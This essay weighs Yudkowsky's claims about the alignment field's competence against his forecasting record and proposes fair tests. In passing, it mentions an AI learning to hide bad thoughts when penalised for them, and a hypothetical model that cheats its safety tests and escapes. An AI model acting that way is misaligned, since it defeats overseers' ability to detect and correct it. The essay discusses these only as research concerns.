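The timing partly supports Yudkowsky. Item 41 covers the years before June 2022, and posts that put people off in spring 2022 can't explain why nobody wrote a list in 2019. His manner might explain it if it had always been the same. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Why does Eliezer make abrasive public comments?* (2025) said it had "been this way the whole time". The commenter recalled asking Yudkowsky when he expected AGI, over lunch at a Cambridge workshop ten years earlier, and said Yudkowsky blew a raspberry and fell asleep.

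People also stay quiet for reasons unrelated to Yudkowsky. Two critics of research on existential risk reported that many effective altruists had privately thanked them for a paper they would not have dared to write themselves. The critics linked this to the power of a few wealthy donors and to fears about careers. Such silence weakens the evidence for item 41 as much as silence Yudkowsky is to blame for.

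### How a society can leave a problem unsolved

Yudkowsky had defended his willingness to contradict experts five years before the list, in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). There he asks when people can reasonably think they may do something unusually well. Aaronson, the computer scientist who later designed OpenAI's watermark, called it "a little gem of a book" in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* and thought Yudkowsky was especially good on how bureaucracies fail.

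The defence starts from the economic idea of an efficient market, in which prices are neither too high nor too low given everything a person could know. Microsoft's share price is close to efficient because thousands of skilled people look for mistakes in it, and anyone who finds one can profit by trading, which also corrects the price.

A market is exploitable if someone who notices a mistake can profit from it. Many mistakes are not exploitable. For example, houses in a city can stay overpriced for years, even though many people know it, because there is no practical way to bet against a house.

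Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to things other than prices. He calls a system adequate if it doesn't leave large, cheap benefits unused. In an adequate medical system, for example, nobody would know of an unused way to save ten thousand lives at ten dollars each. "Civilizational inadequacy" is his name for the thesis that major institutions often fail to meet this standard.

Yudkowsky groups the causes under three headings, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI:

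- The people who decide are not the people who benefit. An executive who wins the race to AGI gets much of the reward, while everyone bears the risk.
- Some people know things that they can't credibly tell others. A researcher may know that her work is better than a rival's, but a funder can't see the difference.
- Everyone is stuck in a bad equilibrium, a situation that nobody can improve by changing course alone. Several companies might all prefer to slow down together, but each would lose by slowing down alone.

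Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, gave much the same reason as the last of these when it dropped its promise not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Readers therefore don't have to trust Yudkowsky to believe that AI development has the kind of incentives he describes.

*Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's first chapter, also takes an example from the history of alignment. It says that before 2015, researchers put plenty of effort into making AI more capable and almost none into aligning it. Someone who trusted universities to find every worthwhile problem would have concluded that there was nothing useful to do. The later growth of the field suggests they would have been wrong.

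One reader thought the word "inadequate" set no clear standard. He pointed out that every murder is a missed chance to save a life for free, but people don't usually conclude from a murder that civilisation is inadequate. He suspected that the real comparison was with an imaginary society of much cleverer people, such as dath ilan. Every society fails by that standard, and failing it doesn't show that any particular institution is easy to improve.

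### 130 light bulbs

Yudkowsky's clearest example is his attempt to treat his wife's severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. By 2014 she had tried sitting in front of a light box for an hour a day without success, but spending part of the winter in Chile had helped. Yudkowsky reasoned that if the sun worked and a small lamp didn't, he should try more light, so he hung 65 LED bulbs in the living room and another 65 in her bedroom.

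Yudkowsky couldn't find a published study of this. He thought it most likely that nobody had tried it, whereas someone who assumed that medicine was adequate would have taken the lack of studies as a sign that the idea was bad. He spent about $600, and her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter and partly in the second, when she had fewer lights. He said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for other people.

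A reader who had looked into light therapy explained how researchers might have missed it. The researchers had found that two hours a day at a brightness of 2,500 lux helped some patients. Few people can spare two hours, so the researchers raised the brightness to 10,000 lux and cut the time to half an hour, which gives the same total exposure. They did not test anything brighter. Light-box makers had helped with the studies and had little reason to pay for research into cheaper, brighter lamps.

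So a person with no medical training could reasonably conclude that the experts hadn't looked, without thinking himself smarter than a doctor. He only needed to notice that nobody would earn much by testing ordinary bulbs and that he could test them himself.

But the example justifies less confidence than the closing items require. Yudkowsky could try the bulbs without being sure they would work. Even if he had given them only a 20% chance, the $600 would have been worth spending, and he would have learned the answer the next winter. In item 42, by contrast, he asks readers to believe that every existing plan fails, and no easy test will settle that before the first critical try.

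The same reader also remembered suggesting very bright lights in a LessWrong post five years earlier, and Yudkowsky had commented on that post. In the book, Yudkowsky calls the idea "the first thought that popped into my mind". It may have been, but people often forget where their ideas came from, so there is reason to be cautious about his claim in item 39 that he found the dangers of AI without prompting.

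### Modest epistemology and "Hero Licensing"

Yudkowsky wrote the book partly against what he calls modest epistemology, the view that people who disagree with experts or the majority should assume they themselves are wrong. The simplest form of this view is that everyone should defer to the average expert. The software developer Hal Finney defended a milder version, in which people follow the majority unless they have very good reasons not to. He argued that the average person would be right more often that way.

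The main argument for modesty is symmetry. If you conclude that someone has poor judgement because their opinion sounds foolish, they can conclude the same about you. Your confidence is little evidence that your judgement is better, because incompetent people are often confident too. In the best-known study of this, people whose test scores were in the bottom half thought on average that they had beaten about 60% of the others.

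Yudkowsky's answer is to examine the institution before examining yourself. Anyone can ask whether its members gain by being right, whether they find out quickly when they are wrong, and whether outsiders can correct them. The answers don't depend on how highly the person asking thinks of himself. They differ between the stock market and a committee whose members lose nothing by a mistake, and a rule of always deferring ignores that difference.

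Deference also makes agreement less informative. If 990 people out of 1,000 hold an opinion only because most others do, their agreement adds nothing to what the other ten found by examining the evidence.

He returned to the subject in item 42. In the text that MIRI republished, he says a pretend plan might fool effective altruists who are too "modest" to trust their own judgement when a serious-looking organisation's plan seems to have gaping holes. Trusting one's own judgement is good advice for people who have read the plan and can identify the hole.

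One reader of the book doubted that Yudkowsky had described his opponents fairly. Yudkowsky portrays modesty as agonising self-doubt, but people like Finney may adjust their estimates towards the majority's without distress. If so, Yudkowsky's complaint that self-doubt wastes time doesn't address their argument.

"Hero Licensing", a dialogue that accompanies the book, deals with the emotional side. It is set in 2010, when Yudkowsky was starting *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction. His younger self thinks it has a real chance of becoming one of the most popular Harry Potter stories. A sceptic called Pat Modesto finds this outrageous, since most such stories attract few readers and Yudkowsky has no standing as a novelist. Yudkowsky comes to think that Pat is less concerned with forecasting the story's success than with objecting to anyone who claims an ability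 before they have the status to go with it, as if ambitious people needed a licence.

The story did become extremely popular. That shows Pat's objection can be wrong, but Yudkowsky chose the example knowing how it had turned out. To find out how often Pat is right, someone would have to count the writers who made similar predictions and failed.

The dialogue is awkward for item 41. The graduate student kept his list private partly because he lacked name recognition, so he was in effect waiting for a licence. Yudkowsky wanted him to speak anyway, which is consistent with "Hero Licensing". But about two weeks earlier, Yudkowsky had told readers that only people who could have written Yudkowsky's own list unprompted were his peers. Many readers could easily have taken that for a new licence, one that Yudkowsky issued.

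### From a flawed field to a correct critic

If a field has bad incentives, its experts may have missed something important, but that doesn't mean a particular critic has found it. Suppose 100 people each believe that such a field has overlooked something, and five of them are right. All 100 can point to the bad incentives, so pointing to them doesn't help anyone identify the five.

Yudkowsky knows that cranks can use the same reasoning. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter, he expects that some people will always find one of his causes of failure at work and conclude that they can do better. He doesn't think any rules of reasoning could be strict enough to stop them. He advises people to check first whether others have already taken the easy gains.

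The book's other main example shows how hard it is to know when one has beaten the experts. Yudkowsky had concluded from reading economists' blogs that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars. The bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody outside the bank could correct them or profit from knowing better. In 2013, under a new governor, the bank began to create much more money. Yudkowsky reported that Japan's economy had been shrinking and then grew by 2.3% after inflation.

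Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the figures. Japan's economy had not been shrinking before 2013, except during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2% that year, and he saw no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation also stayed below the Bank of Japan's 2% target for most of the next nine years. Barnett didn't say the old policy was right, and he broadly shared the view of money that Yudkowsky had taken from blogs. One commenter concluded that Japan had never really tried what Yudkowsky wanted, which leaves Yudkowsky's criticism untested.

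Yudkowsky may therefore have been right about the Bank of Japan. But he thought events had confirmed his judgement when they hadn't, and he repeated the example throughout a book about knowing when to trust one's judgement. Nobel laureates had also criticised the bank's policy, so he was choosing between groups of experts. That is easier than setting his own judgement against nearly everybody's, as he does in the closing items.

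A reader of the first chapter pointed out another trap. Suppose you propose 50 policies, and a government adopts ten, of which eight succeed. Your success rate looks like 80%. But the government probably chose the ten that its own experts found sensible. If 30 of the other 40 would have been disasters, no more than 20 of your 50 ideas were good.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano found no record that would justify deferring to Yudkowsky on alignment. Leaving aside the dispute about Yudkowsky's AI forecasts, he knew of no technological projects or good everyday predictions by Yudkowsky that showed unusual understanding. He also thought MIRI couldn't solve most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely, so its failure to make progress on corrigibility was little evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.

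Someone replied that experts often know more than they can explain, and that a person's confidence should depend on being right, not on being persuasive. That may justify Yudkowsky's own confidence, but it gives nobody else a reason to share it. The person who replied agreed that outsiders should ask for an explanation.

### Judging the arguments without their author

Christiano concluded that "it really does just come down to the arguments". This protects Yudkowsky as much as it limits him, because rejecting his list on the grounds that he is conceited is also a mistake.

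The principle works well for the technical items. Anyone can follow the reasoning in item 27 that penalising an AI for visible bad thoughts partly teaches it to hide them, and the training accident that Google disclosed in October 2026 is evidence for this regardless of Yudkowsky's character.

Setting the author aside works less well for the closing items, because some of their premises are about him. When he says that every plan fails as soon as he looks at it, or that funders can't recognise good work without his help, readers can't judge the claim separately from him. They can only ask him to name the flaws. He and his colleagues have often done so, and readers can then judge each criticism on its merits. But a list of flaws in other people's plans doesn't show that nobody else could have found them.

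Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky couldn't describe his opponents' views well enough to pass for one of them, which people on LessWrong call passing an ideological Turing test. If so, this matters more than his manners, because a critic who misunderstands a plan may see flaws that aren't there. Christiano added that Yudkowsky might not have the energy to set out his arguments so that others could examine them, and that people who think his position is important should do it for him.

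### Yudkowsky on his own manner

The 2025 discussion began because MIRI was raising money and had turned from research to public communication. The person who started it admired Yudkowsky's writing but had found that people's opinion of him affected whether they would read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One recent remark by Yudkowsky seemed especially hard to justify. Asked whether people deserved credit for predicting in 2025 that AGI was less than 30 years away, he answered that it showed only that they were more intelligent than a potted plant. Readers voted the comment down to a score of −43.

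Yudkowsky replied that "being very polite about the house burning down wasn't working". He said that rudeness might not work either, but it takes less time. He also said he was tired and would stop talking if he had to be polite, and that the main plan was for other people to speak to audiences who mind his manner. When someone urged him to learn to be less abrasive, he answered that he had tried when he was younger and had "no reason to believe things go better on the 13th try".

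Yudkowsky's defenders offered several explanations for his sharp replies. One thought that they discourage people from misreading him, and that his blunter approach had done more than his earlier politeness to make people take extinction seriously. The second claim is hard to check because ChatGPT appeared in the same period and would have made people take AI more seriously anyway. Another defender said that almost everyone who argues online a lot ends up snapping at people, and that he found no examples of this in the book or its online supplements, which made up most of Yudkowsky's public writing that year.

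A critic in the same discussion thought the comparison with other bad-tempered writers missed the point, because Yudkowsky insults his allies. Effective altruists had given MIRI much of its money and shared many of its worries. Someone replied that Yudkowsky doesn't regard them as allies, or at least not as good ones. If his judgement of their work in the closing items is right, he has some reason for that view, but he still needs them to listen if their work is to improve.

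## Whether the claim can be tested

Yudkowsky's critics also complain that he makes few claims anyone can check. The harshest version is that the closing items are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them. "Everything happens for a reason," for example, is unfalsifiable because any event fits it.

People often use the word for claims with milder faults. Some claims are only untested. For example, nobody has searched everything written on AI safety before June 2022 for each danger on the list, but someone could do it in a few months. Others are too vague for people to agree on what would refute them, such as the claim in item 38 that the field makes no "real progress". And some are clear, but people can test them only when it is too late to use the answer.

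Yudkowsky has a bet of this last kind, listed in *Bets Registry* by gwern, Yudkowsky and colleagues. A person called Unknown paid him $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky owes $1,000 in return, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly and the world doesn't end. He had to collect in advance because nobody will be left to pay him if he is right.

### What would count against each item

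| Item, in brief | What would count against it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 37: Optimists will learn that the problem is harder than they think | Old forecasts by alignment researchers that turned out accurate or too gloomy | Someone has to collect the forecasts |
| 38: The field makes no real progress and couldn't recognise it | Researchers pick out important work early, and it later proves useful | People disagree about what is useful |
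| 39: People who needed persuading offer little hope | Several such people find lethal problems that Yudkowsky missed | He may deny that the problems are lethal |
| 40: Money can't buy great work from famous outsiders | Several of them produce work that the pessimists build on | Results take years |
| 41: Nobody else could have written the list | A document from before June 2022 that covers most of it | Its author may have read Yudkowsky |
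| 42: Every plan has an obvious hole | A plan whose makers can answer every quick objection | Someone has to judge the answers |
| 43: Surviving worlds don't look like ours | Humanity builds superintelligent AI and survives, with the field much as it was | Nobody could record the opposite result |

All seven items are falsifiable, because each could turn out to be wrong in ways people would notice. But several are hard to refute with one example because Yudkowsky hedges them. In the text MIRI republished, he says famous outsiders "probably do not know where the real difficulties are", and item 39 is partly a report of how hopeful he feels. Ten brilliant physicists who knew where the real difficulties are would refute both statements, but one would not.

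### Ways to explain away a counterexample

Yudkowsky can answer that a problem somebody found isn't one of the real difficulties, as he more or less told Hubinger. This answer is sometimes right, since solving the easy half of an exam question doesn't solve the question. But he could dismiss any discovery this way unless the pessimists say beforehand which difficulties are the real ones, as Soares tried to do when he described the sharp left turn.

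Another possible answer is that the finder learned what to look for from Yudkowsky. Far more people have read the list since 2022, so every year it gets harder to find someone who can attempt the task unprompted. But item 41 also counts finding the list's mistakes as proof of the same ability. People who have read the list can still attempt that, because Yudkowsky can't have told them about mistakes he doesn't know he made.

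He also often judges work that competes with his own, both when he assesses other people's plans and in the corrigibility trial. His judgments may be fair, but other people can't tell whether they are.

His opponents can also explain away evidence against their view. Someone who expects developers to fix problems as they appear can call every accident a useful lesson, however many there are.

### Christiano's demand for forecasts

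Christiano suggested a way to check Yudkowsky's insight without relying on Yudkowsky's own verdicts. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he supposes Yudkowsky would say that the past 20 years had given him a lot of evidence for his intuitions about AI. If so, Christiano argues, those intuitions should help Yudkowsky forecast better than people who lack them.

Christiano offered to make predictions on any question that Yudkowsky thought would show such an advantage. He was also willing to choose questions at random, and expected to do slightly better than Yudkowsky on those. Christiano thinks that if Yudkowsky can't name any question on which his way of thinking does better, people should doubt that it has much evidence behind it, or at least ask for an explanation.

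The pessimists argue that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the path. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. A human opponent can't predict Stockfish's moves without being as good at chess as it is, but can easily predict that it will win.

It is legitimate to predict an outcome without predicting every step toward it. Nobody can follow every molecule in a hot cup of coffee, yet anyone can predict that the coffee will cool to room temperature. But that prediction also rules out some paths, such as the coffee boiling on the table before it cools. People also know that the chess engine Stockfish wins because they have watched it win a huge number of games, whereas nobody has watched a superintelligent AI do anything. And the Stockfish example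 shows at most that such an AI would get what it aimed for, which leaves open whether it would aim for something terrible.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of April 2026 gave a better defence. AI might improve steadily for years while the danger stays close to zero, and then a model only slightly more capable than the last might cheat its way through all its safety tests and escape. Optimists and pessimists would make the same forecasts until shortly before that happened, so nobody could tell from their forecasts who was right. Even if so, the pessimists could say in advance which abilities they expect to make the tests unreliable.

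This defence doesn't cover the closing items. They are about whether researchers can recognise good work or write a sound plan, which is part of the path to human extinction rather than the endpoint itself. If Yudkowsky understands the field as well as he thinks, he should be able to forecast some of what it will do next year.

### The Higgs boson and the basement

Yudkowsky has sometimes made predictions with dates and stakes. In November 2009 he predicted that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, a particle their theory of mass required. According to *Eliezer apparently wrong about higgs boson*, his reason was that he didn't think modern physics "has its act sufficiently together" to predict such a thing.

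Rolf Andreassen, a particle physicist, bet Yudkowsky $25 at even odds that the 2014 edition of the *Review of Particle Physics*, a standard reference work, would contain five-sigma evidence of the Higgs boson. Five sigma is physicists' usual standard for a discovery, and chance alone would produce a signal that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. Researchers at the CERN laboratory announced the discovery in July 2012, and gwern and colleagues record that the evidence appeared in the 2014 edition, so Yudkowsky lost.

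The stake was trivial, but this bet resembles the closing items more than any of his others do. He was judging from outside whether a whole field knew what it was doing, and he judged it too harshly. He could fairly answer that physicists have experiments to correct them and alignment researchers mostly don't, but he didn't give physicists credit for that in 2009.

Yudkowsky expected a small group to build AGI, but he attached no stake or deadline to the prediction. Ben Garfinkel quotes it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI able to reprogram itself, built by a programming team that added a few deep insights of its own to published research. Hanson thought he was underrating computing power and data. The leading AI systems now come from large companies that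 spend enormous sums on both, so Hanson's side looks better, although a small team could technically still get to AGI first.

Yudkowsky had been more definite in 2001, when he expected his own team's AI to surpass human intelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel picked these examples because they were bad and admitted that Yudkowsky would look better in a full survey. Such a survey should also score other people's forecasts from the same years, because a mistake that nearly everyone made is weak evidence about any one forecaster.

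### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky did better in a bet against Christiano himself. In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. The IMO is a two-day contest in which school pupils attempt six hard problems. Christiano settled on 8%, about the same as the forecasting site Metaculus.

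Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to reach the gold standard in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, under the contestants' time limits. They bet no money, only "epistemic credit", which Christiano measured in bits. A forecaster gains one bit over a rival by giving twice as much probability to what happens:

credit to Yudkowsky if an AI wins gold = log₂(16% / 8%) = 1 bit

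credit to Christiano if none does = log₂(92% / 84%) ≈ 0.13 bits

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced an AI that had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers and gave them 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI's model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

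Christiano had set out his conditions in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet. For example, a company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one, or adjust its AI after seeing the problems. He also noted that Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while he himself meant an AI built before the contest. He thought he would have given Yudkowsky's looser version a probability of about 10%. The July results made the difference irrelevant. The market resolved to yes, and a reader reported that Christiano had confirmed it, so Yudkowsky won on the agreed terms.

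Christiano had separately given an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and Yudkowsky didn't bet on that. In 2025 neither company's AI solved Problem 6.

The win is modest evidence of foresight. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, though Yudkowsky gave it a higher probability. One commenter in 2022 believed that most people who worked in deep learning would have put the chance above 16%. Christiano had said beforehand that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that that year's problems were a poor measure of progress. On one coach's scale of difficulty, the five that the AIs solved ranged from 5 to 25 and the sixth was a 50, so the contest didn't test the AIs on anything in between.

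But Christiano had also said that losing might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. By Christiano's own account, Yudkowsky had been closer to the truth on an important question.

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for better questions, including some on which Yudkowsky could make a surprising prediction, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days". Yudkowsky suggested several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet until the end of the world was close enough to rule out four more years of growth.

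### The April 2026 review

In April 2026 lc, a LessWrong user who isn't an alignment researcher, reviewed the list to see how it had held up after four years. Items that lc agreed with and had little to add to got a tick, and most of the list still seemed right to lc. Where an item appeared to imply something about present-day AI, lc asked whether that had come true.

The harshest verdict was on item 8. Yudkowsky argues there that an AI good at solving the problems people want solved will readily be good at ones they would rather it couldn't solve, just as an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. lc thought this had turned out wrong in the way that matters, because companies spend billions of dollars training particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than the rest. Habryka replied that the best-trained skill, software engineering, is one of the dangerous ones,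 and that training models to be good software engineers also makes them good lawyers. Both were guessing how much training in one skill improves others, and wanted to hear from someone with experience at a leading AI company. Item 8 can therefore be tested, and the companies may already know the answer.

lc's general complaint was about vagueness. Yudkowsky often limits his claims to "powerful" AI without saying how powerful, and lc thought such words carried most of the argument. Some commenters answered that lc was using today's models to judge claims about much stronger ones. After one of them objected to the comments on item 19, lc conceded that they attacked a weaker argument than Yudkowsky's and agreed to remove them.

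lc didn't grade the closing items at all. They were less interesting to lc than the technical claims, and an outsider had no experience of the field from which to dispute them. The review is therefore no evidence either way about whether the field can find its own hard problems.

A forecast Christiano made in 2022 bears on his demand for forecasts. He predicted that early transformative AI would train on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects alongside people. lc thought this described the AI of 2026 very well, and came away more impressed with Christiano and less impressed with Yudkowsky.

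lc first wrote that Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who had predicted AI's path precisely. A commenter objected that this was basically just Christiano and that his lead was not large. Christiano had lost the Olympiad bet, and had recently told the commenter that he gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff by his own definition, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Someone else replied that several people had shared Christiano's forecasts, but admitted agreeing with them only after reading his arguments. The first commenter accepted that it wasn't just Christiano, but still thought nobody had predicted the path precisely. lc changed the sentence to "some of the people" Yudkowsky argues with.

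Agreeing with a good forecast is easier than making one, and it counts for little by the standard of item 39. But people who can tell which of two forecasters to believe have the kind of judgement that Yudkowsky thinks the field lacks.

Another commenter found a prediction by Yudkowsky, with a deadline, about alignment research itself. In September 2022 he opened a prediction market on whether, by the end of 2026, people would understand any useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He bet the probability down to 25%. The deadline is clear, but the judges will have to agree on what would have been unfamiliar in 2006. A "no" could mean either that researchers failed to find unfamiliar patterns or that the models contain none.

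### Tests that both sides might accept

The Olympiad bet worked because the two men agreed on terms in advance and someone else graded the answers. The closing items could be tested the same way.

To test the ability in item 41, organisers could give 20 people, including Yudkowsky or someone he considers a peer, the same unpublished alignment plan and a week to list the ways it might fail. An editor would rewrite all the lists in the same plain style, since many judges would recognise Yudkowsky's prose. The pessimists would choose half the judges and their critics the other half, and the judges would rank the lists without knowing who wrote which. The others could have read Yudkowsky's work without spoiling the test, because nobody would have seen the plan. The chance of Yudkowsky or his peer coming top by luck would be 1 in 20 with one plan, and 1 in 8,000 for coming top on all three if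 the organisers used three plans.

If both groups of judges put him well ahead every time, that would be strong evidence of a rare ability. If several others regularly matched him, item 41 would be wrong about how rare the ability is. If each group preferred its own side's lists, that would be weak evidence about anyone's ability, but it would support item 38 by showing that the field can't agree on what a serious problem looks like.

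The two sides could test their foresight with dated predictions. They could agree on ten new kinds of alignment failure that developers might report by the end of 2027, and each side could give every failure a probability. Suppose the pessimists give each failure a 70% chance and their critics give it 40%. Each failure that appears multiplies the odds in the pessimists' favour by 70/40, or 1.75, and each one that doesn't divides them by 60/30, or 2. If seven appear, the odds shift by a factor of about 6 towards the pessimists (1.75⁷ / 2³). If four appear, they shift by a factor of about 7 towards the critics. This assumes that the failures are independent, and if several had the same cause, the result would be weaker evidence.

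If the pessimists clearly did better than their critics, Christiano would have what he asked for. If they did no better, whatever they understand about AI doesn't help them foresee the next year's problems, and they would have to rely on the argument about endpoints. The organisers should also count the failures that neither side had listed. If there were many, the pessimists would also be poor at foreseeing problems.

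A rough version of the test could take less than a year. Teams with finished but unpublished experiments could ask pessimists and their critics to guess the results, then compare how well each side does. The paper "Emergent Misalignment" reports a similar survey, in which other researchers guessed its results.

Item 38 needs a different test, because it is about judging other people's work. One panel from each camp could rate the same 50 new alignment papers and seal the ratings for three years. The organisers would then check which papers' methods still worked on much more capable models. If a panel had rated those papers highly, its members could recognise that kind of progress. If neither panel did better than chance, Yudkowsky's complaint would be right even about research that people can check by experiment. The test would leave out purely conceptual papers, where he thinks the field's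 judgement is worst, because three years of experiments might not show which were right.
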